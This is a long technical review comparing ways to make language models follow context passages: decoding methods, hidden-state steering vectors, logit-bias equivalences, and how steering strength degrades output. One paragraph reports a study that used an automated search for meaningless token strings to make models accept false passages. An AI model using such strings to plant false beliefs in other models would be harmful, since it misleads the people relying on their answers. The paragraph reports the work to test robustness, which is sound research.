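ContextFocus beat COIECD in every reported comparison, including by 31 points with Llama and the standard prompt. But COIECD is a weak representative of output-level methods. It leaves many tokens uncorrected, and on NQ-Swap it scored far below CAD with three of the four models Ma and colleagues tested. Anand and colleagues did not test CAD or AdaCAD.

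The Bob prompt alone raised the averages for ordinary decoding by about 20 points with Llama and 12 with Mistral. On single-step questions, it brought Llama to 70.40%, almost exactly the rate of ContextFocus with the standard prompt. Adding steering to the Bob prompt raised Llama's average by another 13 points, mostly because of gains on multi-step questions. With Llama-3.1-70B, the Bob prompt alone averaged 55.6, steering alone 51.4, and the two together 60.9.

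ContextDPO performed best for both models when combined with the Bob prompt. Its training examples came from ConFiQA, so it had an advantage over ContextFocus, whose vector came from NQ-Swap. Even so, the result suggests that fine-tuning may work better than a run-time edit when a developer can train the model for a known kind of document.

Adding more evidence to the prompt can also help. Lou and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions from NQ-Swap and varied the strength of the evidence from level 1 to level 8, apparently by supplying more passages. Without steering, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 49.4% at level 1 to 73.5% at level 8. Their steering direction added 6.1 points at level 1 but only 1.3 at level 8.

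### A closer contest in October 2026

In the widest comparison so far, Lou and colleagues tested their own direction against eight other methods, including CK-PLUG, which changes token probabilities during decoding. The table shows how often each method gave the passage's answer on NQ-Swap.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
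| CK-PLUG (output) | 53.4 | 55.2 | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| ContextFocus (internal) | 56.8 | 42.3 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| JuICE (internal) | 54.5 | 48.4 | 66.9 | 58.3 |
| SpARE (internal) | 52.7 | 54.4 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| Lou and colleagues' direction (internal) | 55.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 60.2 |

CK-PLUG came within 4 points of the best internal edit shown here for every model, and it beat ContextFocus for three of the four. At moving models toward memory on NQ-Swap, it was 2 to 6 points behind the best method. Some of these gaps mean little, because scores had standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points when Lou and colleagues steered with control directions from random splits of the data.

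The pattern was similar on their seven harder tasks. Lou and colleagues' direction scored higher than CK-PLUG in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, often by less than a point. CK-PLUG beat both ContextFocus and JuICE in 25 combinations. Since CK-PLUG works on the output and the other two edit the model's internals, acting inside the model does not seem to be a decisive advantage.

In the paper's table, the names of three methods don't match their citations. The table credits CK-PLUG to Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, who developed SpARE, but CK-PLUG comes from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) by Bi and colleagues. It also swaps the citations for PH3, which Jin and colleagues developed, and JuICE, which Li and colleagues developed. If only the citations are wrong, the scores are unaffected. If the names are wrong instead, the scores for PH3 and JuICE are swapped, and PH3, not JuICE,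 scored 12.6 points higher with Gemma on the test above.

The paper also bolds some of its own scores as the best when they aren't. With Llama, it bolds its method's 55.5, although ContextFocus scored 56.8 and CSKS, a method that uses proxy models, scored 57.2. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for dated chats, it bolds its scores for Llama and Qwen, although CK-PLUG's are higher. These mistakes don't change the overall pattern of results, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in the table.

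ContextFocus also gained much less here than in its own paper (7.4 points with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 20). This may be partly because Lou and colleagues scored answers more strictly. Neither comparison includes CoRect, which Ma and colleagues tested only against decoding methods, so it is unknown whether CoRect would beat a steering vector.

### Speed, preparation and access

The methods also differ in how much they slow the model down and what they require from it. The next table leaves out the computation needed to process the original prompt, which every method shares.

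| Method | Extra work for each answer | Preparation | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few more words to read | None | Text only |
| CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD, ARR | A second run at every token | None | Next-token probabilities |
| CoRect | Several runs at every token | None | Hidden states and unembedding vectors |
| ContextFocus | One addition at every token | About 13 minutes | Hidden states |
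| Lou and colleagues' direction | One addition at the end of the prompt | Questions the model knows, with false passages | Hidden states |
| SpARE | Edits at the end of the prompt | About 128 examples and a trained autoencoder | Hidden states |
| JuICE | A second run | Four examples | Attention-head outputs |
| ContextDPO | None | 5.6 hours of training | Weights |

Anand and colleagues timed some of these methods on ConFiQA. With Llama-3.1-8B, an answer took 1.91 seconds under ordinary decoding, 5.00 with COIECD, 1.80 with ContextDPO and 1.25 with ContextFocus. ContextFocus was faster overall only because its answers were half as long. Per token, it was about 30% slower than ordinary decoding with Llama and 11% slower with Mistral.

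COIECD's measured time may also make contrastive decoding look slower than it needs to be. The version that Anand and colleagues used runs the model three times, but its formula needs only the predictions with and without the passage, so two runs should be enough. The run without the passage also has a much shorter prompt to process. Even so, contrasting two predictions for every token roughly doubles the computation needed to generate the answer.

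CoRect needs several runs for every token, so it lacks the speed advantage of a simple steering vector. Its compute use is closer to that of contrastive decoding than that of ContextFocus.

Access matters more than speed for anyone using a commercial model. Lou and colleagues note that their method can't be applied directly to closed models because it needs the hidden states. Output-level methods need less access, but still more than many services give. Jiang and colleagues say that ARR, their decoding method, can't run on services that return only text, and name GPT-4 and Claude as examples. CAD's full formula needs every token's score in both runs, so a service that returned probabilities for just a few leading tokens would also be insufficient.

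If a commercial service offers masks, a developer could in principle use one to limit answers to names found in a passage. Otherwise, developers who use closed models mostly have to rely on prompting. Prompting may be enough in simple cases. For example, the five models Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed one-sentence documents when told to use nothing else.

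## Does editing a hidden state change the computation or only the answer?

A higher score doesn't show that editing a hidden state works at a deeper level than forcing output tokens. Ma and colleagues call output-level correction superficial and contrast it with correcting the model's internal mechanism, but their tests count right answers, which either kind of method can produce. Whether an edit works at a deeper level depends on where in the network it acts and how it affects later computation.

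### A last-layer edit is a logit bias

Ignoring normalisation, adding a vector d to the final hidden state changes the logit of each token t by w(t)·d, where w(t) is the token's unembedding vector. Adding these amounts directly to the logits would therefore give the same probabilities. Nothing else in the network would differ, because no later layer uses the final hidden state. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which adding a token's own unembedding vector to the last hidden state makes that token more likely.

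In Llama and similar models, an edit made just before normalisation also rescales all the logits by one common factor. This can make the distribution sharper or flatter but cannot change the ranking of the tokens, so greedy decoding picks the same token as it would with the logit bias alone.

The equivalence also works in the other direction. Let n_ctx and n_pri be the normalised final hidden states with and without the passage. CAD's rule for the logits is then the same as

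z_new(t) = w(t)·(n_ctx + α · (n_ctx − n_pri)).

CAD therefore also works as a steering vector, which is added at the end of the network and changes with every token. ContextFocus uses a similar difference between hidden states, but averages it over many questions and adds it in a middle layer.

However, not every logit bias has a matching hidden-state edit. Llama3-8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so an edit can't set each token's bias independently. At the last layer, output methods can do everything that hidden-state edits can, and more.

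### CoRect as a logit bias

Ma and colleagues justify CoRect by assuming that later layers pass its corrections on unchanged. The following consequence comes from their formulas, although their paper doesn't state it. Let w be the target's unembedding vector and S the total amount by which the edited layers lower the target's logit. Every correction points along w, so together they add

d = α · S · w / ‖w‖²

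to the final hidden state. The logit of any token t therefore changes by

α · S · (w(t)·w) / ‖w‖².

The target gains αS. Other tokens gain or lose depending on their vectors' length and alignment with w. In the earlier two-dimensional example, w is (2, 0), S is 2, and the correction at α = 1 is (1, 0).

| Token's unembedding vector | Change in its logit |
|---|---|
| (2, 0), the target | +2 |
| (1, 1) | +1 |
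| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 |
| (3, 1) | +3 |

The last row shows that a token with a longer vector can gain more than the target. This spill-over might explain some of CoRect's tolerance of misspelt targets. If the wrong fragment in "Ciff Richard" has a vector similar to the right one's, an edit aimed at the wrong fragment also raises the right one. But the same effect would raise a rival answer whose vector resembles the target's, as in the example of the two neighbouring years.

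Under its own assumption, CoRect is a logit bias whose size depends on the prompt. A program could calculate this bias from the formula and add it to the logits without editing the hidden states. Any difference in accuracy between this version and CoRect would have to come from later layers responding to the edit. Ma and colleagues' test against forcing lacked this comparison.

### What an earlier edit can do

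An edit made before the last layer can differ from a logit bias in two ways. First, later layers take the edited state as input, and because they are nonlinear, adding the same vector can have different effects in different prompts. Second, these layers compute a *key* and a *value* from the edited state and store them. When the model writes later tokens, attention compares those tokens with the stored keys to decide which positions to read, and retrieves the corresponding values. An edit can therefore influence the next sentence even after the program stops editing, as long as the program keeps the edited keys and values.

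In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured how edits change as they pass through the network. They trained steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. If layers passed a vector on unchanged, the shift would be identical for every token at every later layer. In Qwen, the shifts were nearly uniform one layer later, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8 to the average shift, but they became less consistent in later layers. Ma and colleagues' assumption may therefore be reasonable across one layer but not across many.

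The vector at Qwen's last layer worked much as the algebra predicts. It mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to each prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector one layer earlier produced a larger gain, but lost that advantage when the researchers added it after the last layer instead of before it. Even one more layer of processing can therefore make an edit do more than a logit bias.

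*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) tested whether steering merely injects a word into the model. Adding the embedding of "Anger" minus that of "Calm" at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL had much less effect than adding the same difference between the hidden states that the preceding layers had computed from those words. The embeddings were also much smaller in magnitude than hidden states at layer 20, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment shows that the preceding layers contribute to the steering vector, but it doesn't show what later layers do with it.

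### Editing a value that the model goes on to use

Later layers may respond to an edit without using it as a new fact. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. An edit can act directly on the output, influence later layers in some unspecified way, or change a value that later steps use according to its meaning.

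A running total shows the difference between changing the computation and changing only the answer. Suppose a model has written 4 and the next instruction is to add 3. If an edit changes the internal value from 4 to 5, the model should write 8. If the instruction is instead to double the total, it should write 10. An edit that only favours the answer 8 would favour it in both cases.

Shih and colleagues built a task with this structure. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the current state after each one. A state consisted of a position on a two-by-two grid and one extra bit, which depended on the order of the moves. They used two sets of rules, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, which each have eight elements.

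They then edited the hidden state at layer 12 of 28, at the token where the model had just written the extra bit. The edit changed a small part of the hidden state so that it represented the opposite bit, but left the written token unchanged. If the model used the edited value, it would compute its next state by applying the next move to the opposite bit.

| Test | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit matches the move applied to the edited value | 80% | 91% |
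| Same, after an equally complex edit in a random direction | about 2% | about 2% |
| Lead over the result that a different move would give | 57 points | 68 points |
| Follows the current move, not the continuation of a copied state | 80% | 90% |

In the third row, the edit's effect changed with the next move, so the edit didn't simply favour one answer. For the last row, the researchers copied the hidden state from another example that had continued differently. The model usually applied the current move instead of reproducing the other example's continuation.

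The edit also affected later steps. When the model generated its own list of states and had made no mistakes before the edit, its final answer followed the edited value in 72% of cases for Q8 and 85% for D8. Mistral-7B, trained the same way, used the edited value 93% and 94% of the time in the one-step test.

In Q8, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the next state's position, removed 94% of the effect. In D8, blocking four connections removed 69%. So the edit worked largely because later positions attended to the edited one, and a last-layer edit cannot work this way.

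The result depended on training the model to write out each state. The same edit had no useful effect on the original Qwen model or on a version trained to give only final answers. An ordinary model reading about housing policy may have no comparable place where an edit could replace 1979 with 1980.

### Function vectors and the size of an edit

Shih and colleagues then tested *function vectors*, an established kind of steering vector that makes a model perform a task, such as translating words into Spanish. They made each vector by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads while the model read ten correct examples of the task and a new question. They then added the vector while the model read a prompt containing the same examples with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat".

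In the Q8 task, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% from editing the stored bit. But the two edits pointed in largely different directions (median cosine 0.25), so the function vector wasn't simply rewriting the stored value, although later layers might have converted the function vector into that value.

The main experiment used present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 new prompts for each. Shih and colleagues measured how much each edit shifted the output towards the right answer relative to a fixed alternative. The reference edit replaced the final prompt token's hidden state with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the reference effect.

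| Edit at the final prompt token | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's state, from the chosen layer onward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct prompt's state, at the chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, reduced to the natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Another task's vector, at the function vector's length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, at the function vector's length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

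The "natural size" is the distance between the hidden states for the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median distance in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Direction still mattered in Llama, where only the vector for the right task worked, but in Qwen the vector for a different task had at least as strong an effect as the right one.

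These vectors worked without recreating the state the model reaches when given correct examples. However, replacing that state at one token and one layer is a demanding test, because the shuffled examples remain in the prompt and later attention layers can attend to them again and undo the change. The researchers also tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

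Two further tests, on more tasks, suggest that the vectors didn't create a lasting new state. In the first, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it several layers later, and its task-specific effect disappeared. Much of the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. In the second, they changed which output label stood for the correct answer. The unsteered models mostly adapted, but the vector's effect didn't switch to the new label.

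The function vectors needed the later layers to work, so they did not act as simple logit biases either. Adding them after the last layer produced effects of only −0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama. Shih and colleagues treat this comparison as inconclusive because another part of it narrowly missed a preset numerical tolerance. A vector of fixed length may also have less influence on the longer hidden states near the end of the network.

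### What this implies for following a passage

The figures of 77 and 26 don't apply to all context-following edits. ContextFocus adds twice the average difference between hidden states with and without the instruction and passage. An average of vectors can't be longer than their average length, so the edit is at most about twice as large as the average change the prompt causes. Lou and colleagues also used small multiples of an average difference. Farahani and colleagues' edit toward memory is closer to the function vectors because it needed a multiplier of 30.

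An edit of natural size doesn't necessarily change a stored fact. ContextFocus and the direction from Lou and colleagues are instead designed to change how much the model relies on the passage as a whole. If they work as intended, the model should also use the passage when it answers related questions.

The case that CoRect changes the computation is weaker. It pushes the hidden state toward one token at the position where the model is about to produce the answer, not where the passage states the fact. In the final layers, where CoRect's linear assumption is most plausible, its effect is also closest to a logit bias. Corrections in earlier layers could do more, but nothing in CoRect's design ensures that later layers will use a push toward "1980" as information about the year the scheme began.

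### Questions that depend on the edited fact

One way to test whether an edit changed the computation or only the answer is to ask follow-up questions. After a method makes the model answer 1980, a researcher could ask in which decade the scheme began, or how long after Thatcher took office. A model that uses 1980 should answer "the 1980s" and "about a year", even if the edit targeted only the tokens of "1980". Varying the question serves the same purpose as varying the move in Shih and colleagues' task. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea by comparing hidden states by the model's responses to operations chosen only after those states have formed.

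The test needs a control because the model can read its own earlier answer. Once "1980" is in the conversation, the model may answer a follow-up correctly even if a program forced the year. The researcher should therefore keep the text identical in both conditions, forcing the answer in one and keeping the edited keys and values in the other. Any difference in the follow-up answers would then come from the edited states. The model can also read the right year in the passage, so the test should use questions where the unedited model answers both the main question and the follow-up from memory.

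Some evidence suggests that the hidden states before a forced word affect the model's later output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted an unlikely word into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model usually apologised and called the word a mistake. It did so less often when the researchers had added a vector for that word to the hidden states before the word appeared, but adding the vector afterwards did not have a similar effect. The experiment tested how the model explained its own reply and did not test whether it would use a fact.

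In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) used follow-up questions to test a method that changes only the prompt, on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used an automated search to find a string of 20 mostly meaningless tokens that made a model accept a false passage, such as one saying that the BBC develops macOS, when placed after it. They then asked when the developer was founded or which country it is based in, which the passage didn't say. They also repeated the original question in a later turn.

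| Answers consistent with the false passage | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Follow-up questions | 16% | 41% | 77% |
| Original question, asked again | 17% | 88% | 32% |

The rows use different sets of questions, but the gap for Llama is too large for this to be the main explanation. The string changed the direct answer almost every time, but most answers that depended on the direct answer stayed the same. When the search also included some follow-up questions, the success rate on new follow-up questions rose to 68% for Llama, 67% for Mistral and 88% for Gemma.

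These results also show that acting through hidden states isn't enough to make an effect extend beyond one question. The string affects the answer only by changing the model's internal computation, but for Llama the effect was mostly limited to one question. Dinh Ho and colleagues recommend checking any context-following method with follow-up and repeated questions. They tested CAD and a steering vector on the original questions, but not on the follow-ups.

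*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) reports the closest test of a hidden-state edit. Jumle told Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters facts such as "My dog's name is Pepper" and recorded how each fact changed the hidden states in three late layers. Jumle then added that change back in a new conversation that did not contain the fact. At most 15% of replies used the fact correctly, compared with 96% to 98% when it was in the prompt. Stronger edits often produced repetition such as "Pepper Pepper Pepper".

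On yes-or-no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?", the models scored 94% with the fact in the prompt and 50% without it, the same as guessing. The edit also never raised the score above 50%. Jumle concludes that the edit stored only a word for the model to say, rather than a fact it could reason from.

In a separate experiment with smaller models, Jumle replaced hidden states to find where a model reads a fact stated in its prompt. In a prompt that named the dog Rocky, replacing the state at "Rocky" with the state at "Pepper" from the original prompt was enough to switch the answer to Pepper. Replacing the state at "dog" in the question had no effect. This suggests that an edit should be made where the passage states the fact if the model is to use it to answer later questions. The memory results are less directly relevant to CoRect, because CoRect keeps the passage in the prompt.

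REMEDI, an older method introduced in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023), gave more encouraging results. It edits the hidden state at a person's name, using a transformation trained on 5,000 examples. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, read a sentence about someone's work and had to choose the person's occupation, the edit raised its accuracy from 55% to 71%. In another test, the edit gave the mathematician Leonhard Euler a career in opera, and the model then wrote that he was born in Venice.

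The edit didn't include the birthplace, so the new occupation seems to have influenced a related fact. But Italy and opera often occur together in text, so an edit that only made opera-related words more likely could have produced the same sentence.

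## Why does the strength of the intervention matter so much?

A stronger intervention makes the model follow its context more often up to a point, beyond which its answers get worse. This happens with both edits to hidden states and changes to the output, and two papers from 2026 try to explain it mathematically.

### CoRect's peak at α = 1

Ma and colleagues varied the strength of CoRect's edit on the unaltered Natural Questions. Accuracy rose steadily up to α = 1, where the edit exactly cancels the feed-forward layers' suppression of the target token, but was lower at α = 2. They suggest that too strong a correction distorts the hidden states, and add that at extreme strengths CoRect degenerates into direct decoding.

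The drift toward forcing could produce this curve without any distortion. Under CoRect's linear assumption, each target takes the lead once α passes its own threshold, g/S, where g is again its distance from the leading token and S the total suppression. Right targets probably tend to have low thresholds, because the model already half favours them. Suppose that raising α from 0 to 1 lets ten right targets and two wrong ones take the lead, and that raising it from 1 to 2 adds two right ones and five wrong ones. If each right target fixes an answer and each wrong one spoils an answer, the model gains eight correct answers and then loses three. (These numbers are invented.)

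The peak shows that the best strength is somewhere near 1 for these questions and for CoRect's other settings, which Ma and colleagues also tuned on Natural Questions. They take it as confirmation that exact neutralising is the most balanced intervention, but one curve on one dataset can't establish that, because a peak at 0.9 or 1.2 would look much the same. The passages in this dataset are also unaltered, so there is often nothing to correct. The best strength could well be higher on NQ-Swap, just as CAD at α = 1 helped Mistral-7B there but harmed it on Natural Questions.

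### Why a token's probability rises and then falls

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed how a much simplified model's predictions change as the multiplier on a steering vector grows. The model's vocabulary is divided into separate groups called *concepts*, such as lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each input text contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely to come next if it belongs to that concept.

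The network is little more than a lookup table with one hidden vector for each text, and an unembedding matrix turns that vector into logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal those in the data.

They build the steering vector in the usual way, as the average hidden vector for texts that show the target concept minus the average for texts that do not. What this vector does to each token depends on a single number:

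M(t) = average log p(t | text with the concept) − average log p(t | text without it).

Adding α times the vector raises the logit of token t by α · M(t), apart from a constant that is the same for every token. The steered probabilities are therefore

p_α(t) ∝ p_0(t) · exp(α · M(t)),

where p_0(t) is the probability without steering. This is the same form as CAD's rule, which uses the logarithm of p_ctx(t) / p_pri(t) in place of M(t).

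Differentiating the formula shows how each probability changes with α:

d log p_α(t) / dα = M(t) − (average M of all tokens, weighted by p_α).

A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current average. As steering gets stronger, it moves probability toward tokens with a high M, which raises the average. Once the average exceeds the M of most tokens, their probabilities start to fall. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and those with the lowest M fall from the start. In the simplified model, M is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The average therefore exceeds the M of off-target tokens first, so their probabilities peak earlier.

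The right-to-buy example shows how this can hurt a correct answer. The passage multiplied the probability of 1980 by 4 and that of 1979 by 0.625. Suppose it also raised the probability of an unrelated word from 0.0001 to 0.01, as in the earlier variation. Taking M as the logarithm of each factor gives the following probabilities.

| α | 1979 | 1980 | Unrelated word | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
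| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.001 |

The probability of 1980 peaks near α = 0.7. It then falls because the passage raised another token's score even more, although the correction keeps raising 1980 relative to 1979.

### Whole concepts and ordinary text

The target concept as a whole behaves more simply than its individual tokens. Its probability keeps rising with α along an S-shaped curve, because every target token has a higher M than every other token. A concept whose tokens all have the lowest M declines steadily. A concept in between, with neither the highest nor the lowest M among its tokens, fades to zero at both extremes. (The paper's text describes this last case as a return to the unsteered level, but its formula gives zero.)

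As the intervention gets stronger, a count of how often the concept appears can keep rising while the output narrows to a handful of words. That may be tolerable if the goal is a cheerful tone, but a factual answer usually needs one particular token, and the probability of that token may already be falling.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out the effect on cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For small α it rises by about

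½ · V · α²,

where V is the variance of M(t) across the model's possible next tokens, averaged over texts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model starts at the minimum. Halving a small strength therefore cuts the damage to a quarter, while the shift in the log-odds between two tokens falls only by half. This is a good argument for using the weakest edit that works.

They conclude that steering necessarily degrades a model's overall performance, which is true in their setting because the unsteered model already predicts the test texts perfectly. But a model that still answers 1979 when given the right passage is not perfect on that question, so steering can improve its prediction there while worsening its predictions elsewhere.

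### At very large strengths the prompt stops mattering

Real transformers normalise their hidden states, which the simplified model does not. As α grows, the added vector αv stays in the residual stream and comes to dominate it. Each later layer normalises its input first, so the layer's own output stays within fixed bounds. The last normalisation then leaves only the direction of v:

logits → W · norm(v),

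where W is the unembedding matrix, as before. The prompt has dropped out of the formula. A vector designed to make a model follow its passage would, at a high enough strength, give the same next-token probabilities for every passage.

As its strength α grows, CoRect becomes close to forcing the target token, but not identical. All its corrections point along the target's unembedding vector w, so the logits approach W · norm(w) and depend only on the target. The target will usually rank first, but a token with a longer unembedding vector in a similar direction could outrank it. If no layer lowers the target's logit, the correction is zero at any α, and the model keeps its own choice.

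Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. For their main results, they built each steering vector from 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt.

The curves mostly had the predicted shapes. Of the eight tokens most likely at α = 200, most rose in probability and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. Another language model judged how often a concept appeared in 32 sampled completions for each of 12 prompts. This frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except where the steered model started producing punctuation. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths, as the formula for the limit implies.

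The theory predicts that the tokens with the highest M will dominate at large strengths. This held when the edit was at the final layer, but generally not when it was at an intermediate one. The theory therefore describes the shape of the curves better than it identifies which tokens dominate, at least in the middle layers, where most context-following edits work. None of these tests used a passage that contradicted the model's memory.

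### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, split the effect of an edit into two quantities. *Preference* is the model's leaning toward the wanted kind of answer over its opposite. *Utility* is its ability to produce a valid answer of either kind. To measure them, they took two fixed answers to each question, one showing the wanted trait and one showing its opposite. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities the model gives to these answers, then

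preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)).

In the last table, 1980 can stand for the wanted answer and 1979 for the unwanted one. As α goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the preference log-odds rise from −0.2 to 1.6 to 3.5, while the utility log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.6 to −2.7. At α = 2 the model is much more likely to print 1980 than 1979, but it will rarely print either.

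Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using questions about psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten assorted concepts. They compared steering vectors with two ways of changing weights, and all three gave similar curves. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at small strengths, then went through a transitional region and flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions before levelling off.

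Utility here is the total probability of two particular texts, so a model would also lose utility if it gave a sensible third answer or the right answer in different words. For example, a chat model that began to reply "According to the passage, the scheme started in 1980" instead of "1980" would appear damaged by this measure.

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues assume that the hidden states a model produces for ordinary inputs lie in or near a limited region, which they call the *activation manifold*. They also assume that later layers handle a hidden state less reliably the further it lies from that region. On this account, steering first moves the state in a useful direction and then carries it somewhere training never prepared the later layers for. They represent the remaining reliability by a factor D(m), where m is the strength. For positive m,

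D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p).

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered state meets the region again, L sets how far it can stray before reliability drops, and p sets how fast it drops. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The two curves then become

preference log-odds = (a·m + c) · D(m) + b

utility log-odds = c′ · D(m) + b′.

The fits are very good. They explain more than 95% of the variation in most cases, and 83% in the worst.

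The formulas fit well, but this is weak evidence for the geometry. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the utility formula has eight, which is plenty to fit a smooth curve with one rise and one fall on each side. Fitting them doesn't involve measuring how far any hidden state is from the region. Other explanations predict the same shapes. Normalisation alone makes the logits, and so the preference, level off at large strengths. The right-to-buy table shows utility collapsing in a calculation that has no hidden states.

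Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method, SPLIT, which rewards a large preference while keeping both answers probable. Steering vectors trained this way did better than earlier ones. On Gemma, the score for expressing a concept rose from 1.70 to 1.85 out of 2, and a combined score that also counts fluency and instruction-following rose from 1.56 to 1.65. These results support treating preference and utility as separate goals, but they provide little evidence about the manifold, because SPLIT's objective uses only the probabilities of the two answers and doesn't include distance from the manifold.

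The hypothesis is still plausible, especially for very large edits such as the function vectors described earlier, which were tens of times longer than the natural difference between prompts. Testing it would require comparing edits that have the same direct effect on the logits but move the hidden state different distances from its usual range.

### How much damage steering does

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) report the broadest measurements of damage in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They tested 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, using each method to bring an assigned concept into answers to ordinary instructions. They scored how clearly the concept appeared, then measured eleven side effects, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, factual knowledge, mathematics, social bias and safety.

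For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent. No edit to hidden states expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also doing more damage overall. This result depended little on how the eleven measures were weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method both expressed the concept more strongly and did less damage than the prompt.

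The next table shows how much scores differ from the unsteered model's on English instructions. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 2, and each pair lists the smaller model first. Every adjustable method ran at the strength that gave it the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
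| A-PSR, trained vectors at every layer | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| S-PSR, the same at one layer | 0.78 / 1.22 | 0.59 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.14 |
| DiffMean, a difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.14 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.13 / 0.23 |
| Spherical Steering, a rotation | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.07 |
| AUSteer, adaptive strength | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.00 / −0.01 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
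| Random control | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.03 |

DiffMean most closely resembles ContextFocus and the direction from Lou and colleagues, which are also differences between averages. In the larger model, it reduced relevance to the instruction almost as much as it increased expression of the concept. But this task exaggerates the conflict between relevance and the concept, because the model has to mention something unrelated to the instruction. A passage that answers the question is already relevant, so the same kind of vector may do less harm when it makes the model follow that passage.

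The edits also damaged general abilities. A-PSR improved concept expression by 1.30 points in the larger model but worsened results on the eleven measures by an average of 12% of the full range. Some weak edits slightly improved the smaller model's score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that some side effects depend on what the vector represents, not just on how far it moves the hidden state.

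### Does rotation avoid the damage?

If the trouble comes from making hidden states unnaturally long, an edit that preserves their length should be safer. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, replace addition with rotation. They choose a plane inside the space of hidden states. One axis, b₁, is the direction of the behaviour they want to control, and the other, b₂, captures how that direction varies between layers. If r is the length of the part of h that lies in the plane, the edit is

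h′ = h − (part of h in the plane) + r · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

The angle θ replaces α. The part of h in the plane changes direction but keeps its length, and the rest of h stays the same.

Rotation within a fixed plane must have some advantage besides preserving length, because the next normalisation would remove any extra length. After normalisation, adding a vector also amounts to a rotation, but it turns the entire state toward v. A large α therefore leaves little of anything else in the state, including what the model has read in the passage. Rotation within a fixed plane changes only the part of the state in that plane, so it preserves the rest at any angle, but it hardly changes a state with little in the plane.

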